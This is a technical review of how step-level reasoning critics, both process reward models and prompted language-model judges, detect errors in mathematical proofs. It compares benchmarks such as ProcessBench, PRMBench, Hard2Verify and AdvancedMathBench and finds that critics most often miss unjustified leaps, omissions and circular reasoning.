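# Subtle logical errors that step-level reasoning critics miss

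## How a step-level critic works and how its mistakes are counted

A step-level critic is a language model that reads a written solution to a problem and judges its individual steps to find whether and where the argument goes wrong. Most research on such critics concerns mathematics. Developers use them to pick the best of several attempted solutions and to reward another model during training, and they hope critics will also help people check reasoning that is too long or too hard to check alone. Comparing the final answer with a known one is easier, but it can miss a bad argument that ends in the right answer, and it does not work for proofs, which have no final answer.

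Some mistakes, such as 7 × 8 = 54, are obvious. Subtle ones can occur even when every line of a solution looks plausible. The solution may assert something that hasn't been proved, skip a case, assume what it sets out to prove, or reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

### What goes in and what comes out

The critic receives the problem and a solution divided into steps. A step is one numbered or separated unit of text, commonly a paragraph. Dividing the solution takes some care because some models put a break after every equation and others run a whole argument together. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model re-insert the paragraph breaks so that each step held a complete piece of reasoning. In some set-ups the critic also receives a reference answer, a final answer that the tester presents as correct.

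A process reward model (PRM) gives each step of a solution a numerical score. Developers build one by further training an ordinary language model on solutions whose steps are labeled for correctness. The labels come from people or from an automatic procedure, often one based on whether a step tends to lead to the right final answer. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), a special marker follows every step, and the probability the model assigns to "Yes" at that marker is the step's score. Zheng and colleagues instead replaced the part of the network that predicts the next word with one that classifies steps as correct or incorrect, and trained the model on PRM800K, a public collection of steps with human labels.

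Turning step scores into a verdict requires a threshold. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) sets it at 0.5. The first step that scores lower counts as the error, and if no step does, the solution passes. If a PRM scores four steps at 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, for example, the third step counts as the error. Ranking whole solutions requires a single number for each one. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies the step scores for some PRMs (0.26 in this example) and takes the lowest score for others (0.4). One of the methods in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) judges a step by how much the score changes from the end of the previous step to the end of the current one.

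A critic's results can depend heavily on its threshold. When Zheng and colleagues tuned the threshold of Skywork-PRM-7B, a PRM from 2024, on grade-school problems, it passed only 31.9% of the sound solutions to Olympiad problems. With a threshold tuned on the Olympiad problems, the same model passed 48.1% and also found slightly more of the errors.

A prompted critic is a general language model that is given instructions instead of special training. Zheng and colleagues' prompt contains the problem and the solution, with paragraphs numbered from 0. The model must review the solution paragraph by paragraph and return the number of the first paragraph that contains an error, or −1 if there is none. One of their test cases asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then states the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ)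 and finishes with n = 28. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model, tested the identity at θ = 30°, found that the two sides have opposite signs, and returned the number of that paragraph.

A prompted critic gives a reason along with a location, which a bare PRM score does not. It can also mark every step. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, had nine models return a list of plus and minus signs because the services used to access them do not reveal the probabilities that a PRM's score depends on.

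### Missed errors and false alarms

A critic can make two kinds of mistakes. A missed error is a flawed step or solution that the critic accepts, and a false alarm is a valid one that it flags as wrong.

The usual statistical names for these mistakes, "false positive" and "false negative", change meaning between papers, so a reader who assumes one definition throughout can get a result backwards. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test of writing and checking advanced proofs, the "positive" case is a valid proof, so a false positive would be an invalid proof that the critic accepts. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term for a valid step that the critic flags as wrong.

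### ProcessBench and its score

ProcessBench, a test set built by Zheng and colleagues, appears throughout later work on critics. Its 3,400 solutions consist of 400 to grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which are mostly of competition or Olympiad difficulty. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, so the mistakes are real model errors rather than planted ones.

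Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics then marked the first error in each solution, or marked the solution as error-free. Three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and, if necessary, a fifth labelled it too, until three agreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded solutions on which no three experts agreed, and about 30% of the material was dropped during labelling.

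Errors include wrong calculations, misapplied concepts and unwarranted assumptions, as well as missing conditions or justifications that affect whether the solution is valid. The experts stopped at the first error because the status of later steps is debatable. If a solution computes x = 2 where x should be 3, and then does faultless algebra with the 2, it is unclear whether that algebra counts as correct.

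ProcessBench has two weaknesses as a measure of subtle errors. First, the experts did not record the type of each error, so the results cannot show which types critics miss. Second, discarding 30% of the solutions may have removed a disproportionate share of the subtle errors, which would make critics look better than they are. Even among the Omni-MATH solutions that were kept, the first three experts agreed at once on 80.1% of the sound solutions but only 47.8% of the flawed ones, and the errors experts disagree about are presumably often the subtle ones.

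Two shares go into the score. Let a be the share of flawed solutions in which the critic names exactly the first error, and b the share of sound solutions that it passes. Then

F1 = 2ab/(a + b).

A critic with a = 0.5 and b = 0.9 has an F1 score of (2 × 0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 + 0.9) = 0.64. F1 usually combines precision and recall, but here it is the harmonic mean of a and b, which is closer to the lower of the two. Balanced accuracy is the plain average, (a + b)/2, which is 0.70 for the same critic. Studies that report balanced accuracy often count a flawed solution as caught if the critic rejects it, even if the critic places the error at the wrong step.

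Recall is the share of flawed solutions that the critic catches, or a without b. Quoting recall alone is misleading, as some of Zheng and colleagues' results on the OlympiadBench problems show. All figures are percentages, and balanced accuracy is the average of the two columns before it.

| Critic | First error located | Sound solutions passed | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.4 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 2.8 |
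| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 31.0 | 94.1 | 62.6 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 2.1 | 99.1 | 50.6 | 4.1 |
| o1-mini | 80.2 | 95.6 | 87.9 | 87.2 |

The two Llama models have equal recall, but the smaller one flags errors in nearly every sound solution, so its flags carry almost no information. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct passes nearly everything, yet its balanced accuracy is still about 50. F1 appropriately scores both the smaller Llama model and the Qwen model near zero.

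F1 also does not distinguish between two ways a critic can fail on a flawed solution. The critic can miss the error or flag a valid step before it, and a counts both failures the same way. Sun and colleagues measured them separately on LSR-Ben, a set of 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems. GPT-5.5, with its extended "thinking" mode off, flagged a valid step before the real error in 41.7% of the flawed solutions and missed the real error in 18.1%. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a large PRM, the figures were 16.6% and 56.7%. A low value of a therefore does not by itself show that a critic overlooks errors, since GPT-5.5's failures on this set were mostly false alarms.

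A critic may also reject an invalid proof for the wrong reason. *AdvancedMathBench* reports that GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs. The share fell to 55.1% when rejections counted only if an automatic checker found that the reason and location also matched the experts' notes. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore gave the wrong reason or location. Any test scored only on a yes-or-no verdict for the whole solution will count those rejections as correct.

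### Where current models stand

The scores that Zheng and colleagues published in 2024 are now out of date. Averaged over the four collections, the best PRM then available to download had an F1 of 42.1, and the one they trained reached 56.5. GPT-4o, as a prompted critic, scored 61.9, and the reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9. Zheng and colleagues concluded that PRMs generally did worse than good prompted critics, partly because a prompted critic can reason before giving its verdict.

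Sun and colleagues reran ProcessBench with newer models. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 84.4 with thinking on and 83.4 with it off, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 81.0 and 79.8, and GPT-5.5 scored 80.1 and 72.7. The best PRM in their comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3. The old gap between the two kinds of critic is now small, at least on this test.

Surprisingly, none of these reaches o1-mini's 2024 score. This is weak evidence of a decline, because the two teams ran their tests separately and may have used different prompts and sampling. Labeling errors may also limit scores. Zheng and colleagues concede that some error locations could be wrong, particularly for Olympiad problems, and a critic loses points if it correctly flags an error the experts missed. Differences of a few points near the top of ProcessBench probably mean little.

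It is clearer that a good ProcessBench score does not carry over to other material. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), people spent over 500 hours labelling the steps of leading models' solutions to recent, difficult and open-ended problems. At finding the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Outside mathematics, the drop is similar for PRMs and smaller for the best prompted critics. On LSR-Ben, Sun and colleagues report an average of 37.4 for the same PRM and 64.4 for Gemini 3.8 Flash with thinking on.

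### One problem, five faulty solutions

None of these totals separates the missed errors by kind. The kinds are easier to tell apart with a small example, such as finding the least value of x + 4/x for x > 0. The answer is 4. A sound solution uses the identity x + 4/x − 4 = (x − 2)²/x. The right side is never negative for positive x and is 0 when x = 2, so the original expression never goes below 4 and equals 4 at x = 2.

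Suppose a solution tries x = 1, 2 and 4, gets the values 5, 4 and 5, and concludes that the least value is 4. The calculations and the answer are right, but the reasoning is wrong because checking three values of x doesn't rule out a lower result at another x.

Another solution contains the line "Clearly the minimum is where the two terms are equal." Setting x = 4/x gives x = 2 and again the value 4. The line is an unjustified assertion. It is true here because the product of the two terms is always 4, but the solution does not include this reason, and the rule is not true in general. For x + 4/x², the sum is about 3.17 where the terms are equal, but the minimum is 3, at x = 2. The unjustified assertion leaves a gap, meaning that the step does not follow from what the solution has stated, although its claim may be true.

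A more careful writer might prove that x + 4/x is at least 4 and conclude that 4 is its least value. The mistake is an omission, because the proof never shows that x = 2 gives 4. A lower bound alone is not enough, since the expression is also at least 3, and 3 is not its least value.

The circular version starts from the inequality to be proved, x + 4/x ≥ 4. It multiplies by x to get x² + 4 ≥ 4x, rearranges this to (x − 2)² ≥ 0, and observes that a square is never negative. This assumes the conclusion and derives something true from it, which doesn't prove the conclusion, because a false statement can also imply a true one. For example, squaring both sides of −1 = 1 gives 1 = 1. Here the steps can be reversed because x is positive, and running them backwards gives a valid proof, so whether a critic should flag the argument depends on how strictly one reads it.

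The last solution uses calculus but differentiates 4/x as −4/x instead of −4/x². Setting 1 − 4/x to zero gives x = 4 and the value 5. The slip is plausible because the method is right, the wrong derivative looks much like the right one, and the expression does equal 5 at x = 4.

These errors occur in different places. The faulty derivative is inside a single step, and someone who saw only that line could correct it. In the trial of three values and the circular proof, each line may be acceptable on its own, and the fault is in how the writer infers one step from others or uses one claim to support another. The check that 4 is attained is missing entirely. The "clearly" step is a borderline case because its justification is missing, but the line that needs it is on the page.

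A critic's output favours errors visible inside a step, because a PRM scores individual steps and a prompted critic has to return a step number. When the error is an omission, there may be no false line to mark, and the critic can at best object to the step that draws the conclusion too soon. This suggests the hypothesis that critics should do best on errors visible inside a step, and worse on errors that lie between steps or consist of something missing, even when the mathematics is elementary. The hypothesis could be wrong, since a critic also reads the earlier steps and might miss a slip like −4/x because the line looks ordinary.

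## Which kinds of error critics miss most often

Testing that hypothesis requires flawed solutions whose errors are sorted by type. For two benchmarks from 2025, a language model inserted errors of a chosen type into correct solutions. Two newer benchmarks use mistakes that strong models made on their own in olympiad or university-level proofs.

### Nine categories of solution

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,216 solutions with 83,456 labelled steps. GPT-4o produced them by rewriting correct solutions from PRM800K so that each contained errors of a single category. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the results and judged over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable. If the rest are similar, several hundred solutions may have faulty labels.

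The benchmark groups its categories under three headings. Simplicity covers redundant steps and circular logic, which here means an argument that loops back to an earlier step. Soundness covers false statements, contradictions between steps, rules used in a setting where they don't apply, and false statements made with great confidence. Sensitivity covers missing conditions or premises, and deceptive statements, which look right but have been subtly altered. Sensitivity also includes 165 solutions with no errors, which test whether a critic accepts several correct approaches to the same problem.

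Song and colleagues score critics with the PRMScore, a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct steps and one for recognising flawed ones. A score in the low fifties indicates very little ability to find errors. An average solution in the set has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are flawed, so with equal weights a critic that passed every step would score about 46. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B scores 54.2 and catches only 13.0% of flawed steps.

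Every group of critics scores lowest on redundancy, circular logic and missing conditions. The 14 PRMs average 50.5, 52.9 and 54.4 on these categories, respectively. Four proprietary models prompted as critics average 64.6, 62.0 and 61.6, and seven open models prompted the same way average 51.0, 50.1 and 51.2. Plain false statements are easier, with averages of 61.5 for the PRMs and 72.4 for the proprietary models. People score between 80 and 82 on the three categories and 83.8 overall, so they find these errors only slightly harder than the rest.

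The result for missing conditions fits the hypothesis that critics do worse on errors that aren't visible inside a step. Redundancy is weaker evidence, because a redundant step is usually true and validly derived, so a PRM trained to score correctness should accept it. The PRM with the best redundancy score, ReasonEval-7B at 61.0, belongs to a family trained to rate redundancy as well as validity.

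Song and colleagues conclude that simplicity is the most challenging area. However, their sensitivity average includes error-free solutions, on which a critic that passes everything gets a perfect score. Without those solutions, the proprietary models average nearly the same on sensitivity (63.6) and simplicity (63.3).

PRMs score about ten points lower overall than proprietary prompted critics (57.7 against 67.6), but older and weaker PRMs account for much of the gap. The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scores 68.2, close to the best prompted critics at 68.8. It does better than any prompted critic on confident false statements (78.6 against at most 75.4) and on deceptive ones (71.2 against at most 68.0). It does far worse than the best prompted critic on redundancy (50.4 against 68.5) and a little worse on missing conditions (60.3 against 63.3).

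Song and colleagues also had seven PRMs choose among eight attempts at each problem, and found almost no relation between a PRM's score on this benchmark and how well it picked answers. Math-Shepherd-7B, with a PRMScore of 47.0, chose correctly slightly more often than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored 65.5. But the PRMs' success rates all fell between 72.7% and 75.1%, so there was little variation to explain.

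### Reasoning patterns and the position of the error

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic-PRMBench*, sorted errors by the job that the faulty step does in the solution. They distinguish six patterns:

- transformation, which restates the problem
- decomposition, which splits it into smaller problems
- regather, which collects the relevant facts and principles
- deduction, which draws a conclusion from premises
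- verification, which checks earlier steps
- integration, which combines results into a final conclusion

There are 20 subtypes of error within these patterns. Li and colleagues trained a model to write solutions with every step tagged by pattern, and kept the solutions that had the right answer and passed a step-by-step check by GPT-4o. GPT-4o then inserted errors into these solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro discarded any solution whose error was implausible or of the wrong type, which left 2,995. Three annotators repeated Gemini's check on a tenth of the data and agreed with Gemini 93.3% of the time.

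Critics did worst on the first three patterns. Averaged over subtypes, the best PRM tested, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, has a PRMScore of 57.2 for decomposition and 79.2 for integration. The best prompted critic, o3-mini, scores 65.2 and 81.3. Li and colleagues suggest that the first three patterns are rare in the data used to train PRMs.

The position of the first error is another plausible explanation. On average, the first error comes at step 1.5 for transformation, about step 3 for decomposition and regather, 5.4 for deduction, 6.9 for verification and 7.2 for integration. The average scores of PRMs and of prompted critics rise in the same order. Li and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and o3-mini tend to report errors later than they occur, which would lower their scores most when the error comes early.

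Error position also complicates the PRMBench results. The first error comes at step 4.9 on average for circular logic and 6.2 for missing conditions, but at 11.4 for confident false statements. Song and colleagues found that PRMs catch later errors more often, so PRMs may struggle with circular logic and missing conditions partly because those errors come early. Position can't be the whole explanation, because the proprietary critics did about equally well at all positions and still had their lowest scores on the same three categories.

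### Natural errors in hard proofs

For *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 problems from ten recent olympiads. Fifty-two annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labelled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. Labelling one solution took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review followed. The annotators marked 780 of the steps as wrong.

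The 29 critics tested on this material vary widely. GPT-5 flagged 78.7% of the flawed steps and passed 94.4% of the correct ones. GPT-4.1 flagged 14.1% and passed 98.2%, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct flagged 10.1% and passed 98.4%. The prompted critics' F1 scores, calculated as for ProcessBench but over all steps, range from 18.4 to 85.8. Weak prompted critics fail mainly by accepting flawed steps, but some weak PRMs also reject many correct ones. Skywork-PRM-7B did worse than chance, flagging only 25.5% of the flawed steps and passing only 51.6% of the correct ones.

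How hard an error is to find also depends on which model made it. When GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each checked solutions by all three models, all of them caught Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes most easily. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed the most errors in Gemini's solutions. Longer reasoning by the critic helped, raising the F1 of gpt-oss-120B from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest.

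The annotators did not sort these errors by type, but *Hard2Verify* includes two errors that Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality for a single input, then claimed it held in general. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 divided an argument into cases and left one out.

Critics often, but not always, err by accepting too much. In one proof-checking test in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), every model rejected more valid proofs than it accepted faulty ones. DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 valid proofs. However, the test had only 53 faulty proofs, which limited how many errors a model could miss, and DeepSeek-Reasoner accepted 28 of them. Gemini 3.1 accepted none, so a critic can do well on these proofs without missing errors.

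*QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, found that model graders sometimes identified a fatal error and still gave generous partial credit. They also overlooked omissions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 0.9 out of 1 to a graph theory proof that left out a necessary connectivity assumption, while GPT-5.2 Pro caught the omission.

*AdvancedMathBench*, from July 2026, gives the best available breakdown of natural errors that critics miss. Experts with doctoral-level training labelled 888 model-written proofs for problems ranging from undergraduate level to doctoral qualifying examinations. The set favours proofs that are hard to judge, because it was drawn from plausible proofs on which a model's verdicts varied when it judged them several times.

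GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting accepted invalid proofs 112 times. In 51 cases (45.5%), the missed error was an unjustified logical leap. Computational errors accounted for 15 cases, incomplete arguments for 14, misread problems for 11, references to the wrong earlier step for 11, and circular reasoning for 3. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much weaker critic, accepted invalid proofs 251 times. Logical leaps made up 39.8% of these cases, incomplete arguments 17.9%, and circular reasoning 2.4%.

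These are shares of all misses rather than miss rates, so circular reasoning may have a small share either because critics catch it or because it is rare. When the same two models write proofs, leaps cause 13.8% of GPT-5.5's failures and 23.2% of Intern's, well below their share of the misses. Trying to prove the wrong thing, for example by declaring a true statement false, accounts for 28.7% and 20.3% of the failures but almost none of the misses. This suggests that critics easily spot a proof aimed at the wrong conclusion but struggle with leaps. The comparison is only suggestive, because the checking set also included proofs by other models and the selection removed easy cases.

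*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) also provides smaller-scale evidence that critics miss gaps in reasoning. It examined 17 solutions on which its own checker and GPT-5.4 disagreed. The checker wrongly accepted ten of them, and all ten omitted an important reasoning step.

### Writing proofs and checking them

In *AdvancedMathBench*, models that were better at writing proofs were not always better at checking them. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting had the largest share of proofs that passed, 64.5% on undergraduate problems and 48.9% on qualifying-exam problems, compared with 54.0% and 40.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The two were about the same as checkers, with F1 scores of 64.9 for GPT-5.5 and 65.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro when a rejection counts only if it gives the right reason. Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best writer on the undergraduate problems but one of the weakest checkers, because it rejected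 only 35.0% of invalid proofs for the right reason.

The study ranked eleven models on writing and checking proofs, using 31 qualifying-exam problems that appear in both tests. Models that ranked higher at writing tended to reject more invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.784) but pass fewer valid ones (−0.492). Overall checking scores can hide both effects; their rank correlation with writing was only 0.214. On these problems, GPT-5.5 passed 53.3% of valid proofs and caught 63.7% of invalid ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 99.5% and caught 41.4%. Their F1 scores were nearly identical, at 58.0 and 58.5.

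Eleven models are too few to show that a correlation of 0.214 differs from zero, or from a fairly strong correlation. The writing scores are also uncertain because an automatic checker assigned them. The correlation with rejecting invalid proofs is large enough to take more seriously.

*Hard2Verify* concludes, more optimistically, that checking tends to be easier than solving. For most problems, each of its three models labelled a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. But this is a weak test, because a critic can match the writer without finding a single error. If 60% of the steps in a solution are correct, a critic that passes every step labels 60% of them correctly.

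### Inserted errors and natural ones

Inserting errors into correct solutions takes little effort and lets researchers collect equal numbers of each type, but *Hard2Verify* argues that these errors may not resemble the mistakes models really make. In the earlier example, a solver who mistakes the derivative for 1 − 4/x instead of 1 − 4/x² goes on to get x = 4. If someone inserts the same error into a correct solution and leaves the next line as x = 2, the two lines conflict, and a critic can notice this without checking the derivative.

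The choice of errors can also introduce bias. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) reports that logical gaps make up 35% of its Trojan-Bench(H) set partly because they are easier to control and spot. Filtering may have a similar effect in Socratic-PRMBench, which kept a solution only if Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the inserted error. Errors too subtle for Gemini, the kind that matter most here, were therefore liable to be removed. Gemini was also one of the critics tested, but it gained no obvious advantage and finished behind o3-mini and QwQ-32B.

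On a narrow enough task, inserted errors can closely match natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) collected 100 faulty multiplications and generated 10,000 inserted errors at the point where each went wrong. These included between 95.3% and 99.0% of the models' own errors, depending on the model. But multiplication can go wrong in only a limited number of ways, and nobody could list the possible gaps in an olympiad proof this way.

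No clean comparison shows how much natural errors affect critics' detection rates. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B caught 42.9% of the flawed steps in Socratic-PRMBench and 28.0% in Hard2Verify. Hard2Verify's natural errors might explain the drop, but its problems are also harder and its labelling rule is stricter.

### Different rules for what counts as an error

Suppose the second step of a four-step solution is wrong, and the third and fourth follow correctly from it. ProcessBench records one error, at the second step. Hard2Verify also counts the third and fourth steps as wrong, because they depend on a mistake. A critic that flags only the second step gets this solution right on ProcessBench but catches one of the three wrong steps under Hard2Verify's rule.

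This rule lowers some critics' scores, but weak critics accept too many flawed solutions even without it. When a critic gets credit for flagging any step in a flawed solution, GPT-5 catches 93.7% of flawed solutions, GPT-4.1 20.3% and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 16.5%.

For omissions, Hard2Verify's annotators marked the step that stated the incomplete result, or the last step if the whole proof left out a case.

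The experts for *AdvancedMathBench* separated fatal errors, which invalidate the proof, from recoverable ones such as a notation slip. They recorded both because the first error in a proof is often trivial. Under the benchmark's scoring instructions, however, a proof is correct only if it has neither kind, so a critic can lose credit for passing a proof whose only error is recoverable. In PRMBench, even a true, harmless step can count as an error if it is redundant.

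### Where the rankings disagree

The table gives PRMScores for PRMBench and Socratic-PRMBench but percentages of errors caught for the other two benchmarks, so figures can't be compared across the two scales. The prompted average for PRMBench covers the four proprietary models, and the Socratic-PRMBench figures are averages over subtypes.

| Error type | Benchmark | Average PRM | Average prompted critic | Best critic | Newest models tested |
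|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | PRMBench | 50.5 | 64.6 | 68.5 | Early 2025 |
| Circular logic | PRMBench | 52.9 | 62.0 | 63.8 | Early 2025 |
| Missing condition | PRMBench | 54.4 | 61.6 | 63.3 | Early 2025 |
| Rule from another setting | PRMBench | 56.3 | 70.4 | 73.8 | Early 2025 |
| Contradiction between steps | PRMBench | 58.1 | 68.6 | 72.3 | Early 2025 |
| Deceptive statement | PRMBench | 59.5 | 65.6 | 71.2 | Early 2025 |
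| False statement | PRMBench | 61.5 | 72.4 | 74.5 | Early 2025 |
| Confident false statement | PRMBench | 64.2 | 70.7 | 78.6 | Early 2025 |
| Transformation | Socratic-PRMBench | 50.5 | 63.3 | 64.9 | Spring 2025 |
| Decomposition | Socratic-PRMBench | 50.8 | 65.4 | 65.9 | Spring 2025 |
| Regather | Socratic-PRMBench | 51.1 | 65.4 | 67.2 | Spring 2025 |
| Deduction | Socratic-PRMBench | 56.3 | 74.2 | 78.9 | Spring 2025 |
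| Verification | Socratic-PRMBench | 57.7 | 76.0 | 78.2 | Spring 2025 |
| Integration | Socratic-PRMBench | 62.3 | 78.0 | 81.3 | Spring 2025 |
| All types, flawed steps flagged | Hard2Verify | 24.0% | 41.7% | 78.7% | September 2025 |
| All types, invalid proofs rejected for the right reason | AdvancedMathBench | not tested | 45.2% | 55.8% | Mid-2026 |

Critics struggle to detect redundancy in both benchmarks with inserted errors, but the results for omissions differ. Missing conditions are the proprietary critics' worst category in PRMBench. In Li and colleagues' results, omissions are no harder than other errors for the prompted critics, which average 71.4 both on the four subtypes where something is missing and over all 20 subtypes.

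Li and colleagues' results also differ from those in *AdvancedMathBench* on faulty inferences. Unjustified leaps are the largest group of missed errors in *AdvancedMathBench*, but Li and colleagues find that invalid conclusions drawn from correct premises are one of the easiest subtypes, with prompted critics averaging 80.4. The definitions may explain the difference, because an invalid conclusion is usually a false claim that a critic can check directly, whereas the claim at the end of a leap may be true.

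The same type of error can be easier to detect in one kind of step than in another. In Socratic-PRMBench, prompted critics average 59.8 on inconsistencies in steps that restate the problem, 73.8 on those in deductions and 83.9 on those in steps that combine earlier results. That range is wider than the gap between any two error categories in PRMBench for the proprietary critics, so ranking errors by type alone leaves out the important effect of the kind of step.

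Missed computational errors count against the hypothesis that errors visible inside a step are the easiest to catch. Critics score relatively well on false statements in PRMBench, but GPT-5.5 missed about as many computational errors as incomplete arguments in *AdvancedMathBench*.

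## Unjustified assertions and skipped steps

Unjustified leaps accounted for almost half of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted in *AdvancedMathBench*. They are hard to catch partly because a critic can check whether a claim is true, or at least plausible, without checking whether it follows from what the solution has already stated.

A claim can be true but unjustified. In the earlier example, "Clearly the minimum is where the two terms are equal" is true of x + 4/x, but the solution gave no reason for it. A false claim can also follow validly from an earlier mistake.

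Let P stand for everything the solution has stated or cited in support of a step, S for the step's claim, and K for everything else the critic knows. Writing ⊢ for "implies", a strict check asks whether

P ⊢ S.

A critic that draws on its own knowledge instead checks whether

P, K ⊢ S,

which is a much weaker test. If K already contains S, the step passes no matter what P is. A knowledgeable critic can therefore supply a missing premise without noticing that the solution never did.

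### A step with a missing rule

*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of this. LogicGraph is a set of 900 logic puzzles written as realistic scenarios. Each puzzle lists facts and rules, gives a conclusion to derive from them, and has between 2 and 19 valid derivations. At every step, the solver must cite the facts, rules or earlier steps it uses.

In one puzzle solution, the open model QwQ-32B concluded "controlled" from "operational", which it had already derived, and "dispensers", which was a given fact. The puzzle has a rule that anything operational with dispensers is controlled, but the solution didn't cite it, and without that rule the conclusion doesn't follow from the cited premises. A formal checker rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it. When another model's solution to the same puzzle cited the rule, the checker and the judges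 all accepted it.

The formal checker combines a language model with Prover9, an automated theorem prover. The language model translates each step into logical notation, listing only the premises that the step uses, and Prover9 tests whether those premises imply the conclusion. Prover9 has no built-in facts about dispensers, so it can't fill in the rule. The language model could add a missing premise by mistake, but the results suggest that this is rare.

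Wu and colleagues measured each method's reliability by comparing its verdicts with those of four graduate students, who all co-authored the study. The figures are percentages of agreement.

| Method | Steps | Whole proofs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp translating for Prover9 | 98.8 | 95.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge | 77.3 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge, with thinking | 87.2 | 83.6 |
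| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | 86.1 | 83.9 |

The first two rows use the same model. It translated the steps well enough for Prover9 to judge them almost perfectly, but its own judgments differed from the annotators' on more than a fifth of the steps. Its errors therefore came mostly from deciding what follows from what, not from misreading the steps.

These figures are not miss rates, because some of the disagreements are false alarms. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rejected a valid step that combined several inferences. The judges also had reference solutions, which may have made it easier for them to fill in a missing rule.

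QwQ-32B's mistake was arguably harmless, because any reader could find the rule in the puzzle and repair the step. But a critic that fills in rules without flagging them might also do so when the rule is false or appears nowhere in the problem. The agreement rates don't separate these cases.

Some evidence suggests that models can notice missing premises when asked about them directly. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) gave OpenAI's o4-mini sets of axioms from SNOMED CT, a large medical terminology, some of which were not sufficient to derive a stated conclusion. The model identified which sets were sufficient with an F1 score of around 0.93, whether one axiom was missing or four. The task didn't involve judging a finished proof, and the axioms were in formal notation. Still, the result suggests that critics fill in missing premises partly because they aren't asked whether the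 stated premises are sufficient, and not only because they can't tell.

### Four forms of unsupported claim

Most mathematical proofs don't come with a list of permitted rules, so it is harder to tell what a step is missing. An unsupported claim can take at least four forms, and a critic needs a different check for each.

One problem in *QEDBENCH* asks for a proof about two number systems that extend the rational numbers. Several models stated without proof that a structure-preserving map between the two leaves every rational number unchanged. This is true and takes only a few lines to prove. The map must send 1 to 1, so it fixes every whole number and therefore every fraction. Human experts marked the proofs down partly for omitting this argument. A critic that only checks whether claims are true will miss this kind of gap.

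A proof can state a false lemma as if it were a known result. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, call this "premise smuggling". Their main example comes from First Proof, a set of ten questions that arose in mathematicians' own research and had no published answers. The first question asks whether a probability measure from quantum field theory is equivalent to a shifted version of itself, meaning that both give probability zero to exactly the same events, and the answer is no.

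A model answered yes because it assumed that the original measure was equivalent to a simpler one, the Gaussian free field. It called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", but the claim is false in three dimensions, the case in question. The rest of the argument followed from this premise. A critic that checked only the inferences would find nothing wrong, and one without knowledge of the field might mistake the premise for an established result.

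Knowledge of the relevant mathematics should help critics catch false lemmas, but they don't always apply it. Another QEDBENCH problem is to prove a false statement. One model's proof relied on the false claim that polynomials in two variables, x and y, form a principal ideal domain, which would mean that a single polynomial generates each ideal. The ideal generated by x and y is a standard counterexample. Human experts gave the proof 0 out of 1, but nearly every model judge gave 0.9 to proofs that relied on such claims.

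Models may be especially likely to invent a lemma when they are given the conclusion to prove. Wu and colleagues found that solvers' errors on LogicGraph were mostly invalid deductions and insufficient premises. They suggest that a solver that can't find a valid route to the required conclusion tends to make up an intermediate claim to reach it.

A solution can cite a real theorem in a case where the theorem's conditions don't hold. For example, it might claim that x + 4/x has a minimum for x > 0 because a continuous function on a closed, bounded interval has a minimum. The conclusion is right, but the theorem doesn't apply, because the set of positive numbers is neither closed nor bounded. The same argument would "prove" that 1/x has a minimum for x > 0, which is false. To catch the mistake, a critic has to recall the theorem's conditions and compare them with the problem.

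Banerjee and Bhattacharjee found a research-level example in which Gemini 2.5 Flash applied a known integral formula to an integral with an extra factor in the integrand, which the formula does not cover. Prompted critics did not find errors of this type especially hard to catch when GPT-4o inserted them for PRMBench, but those problems were much easier, and a critic was more likely to know the conditions of the rules involved.

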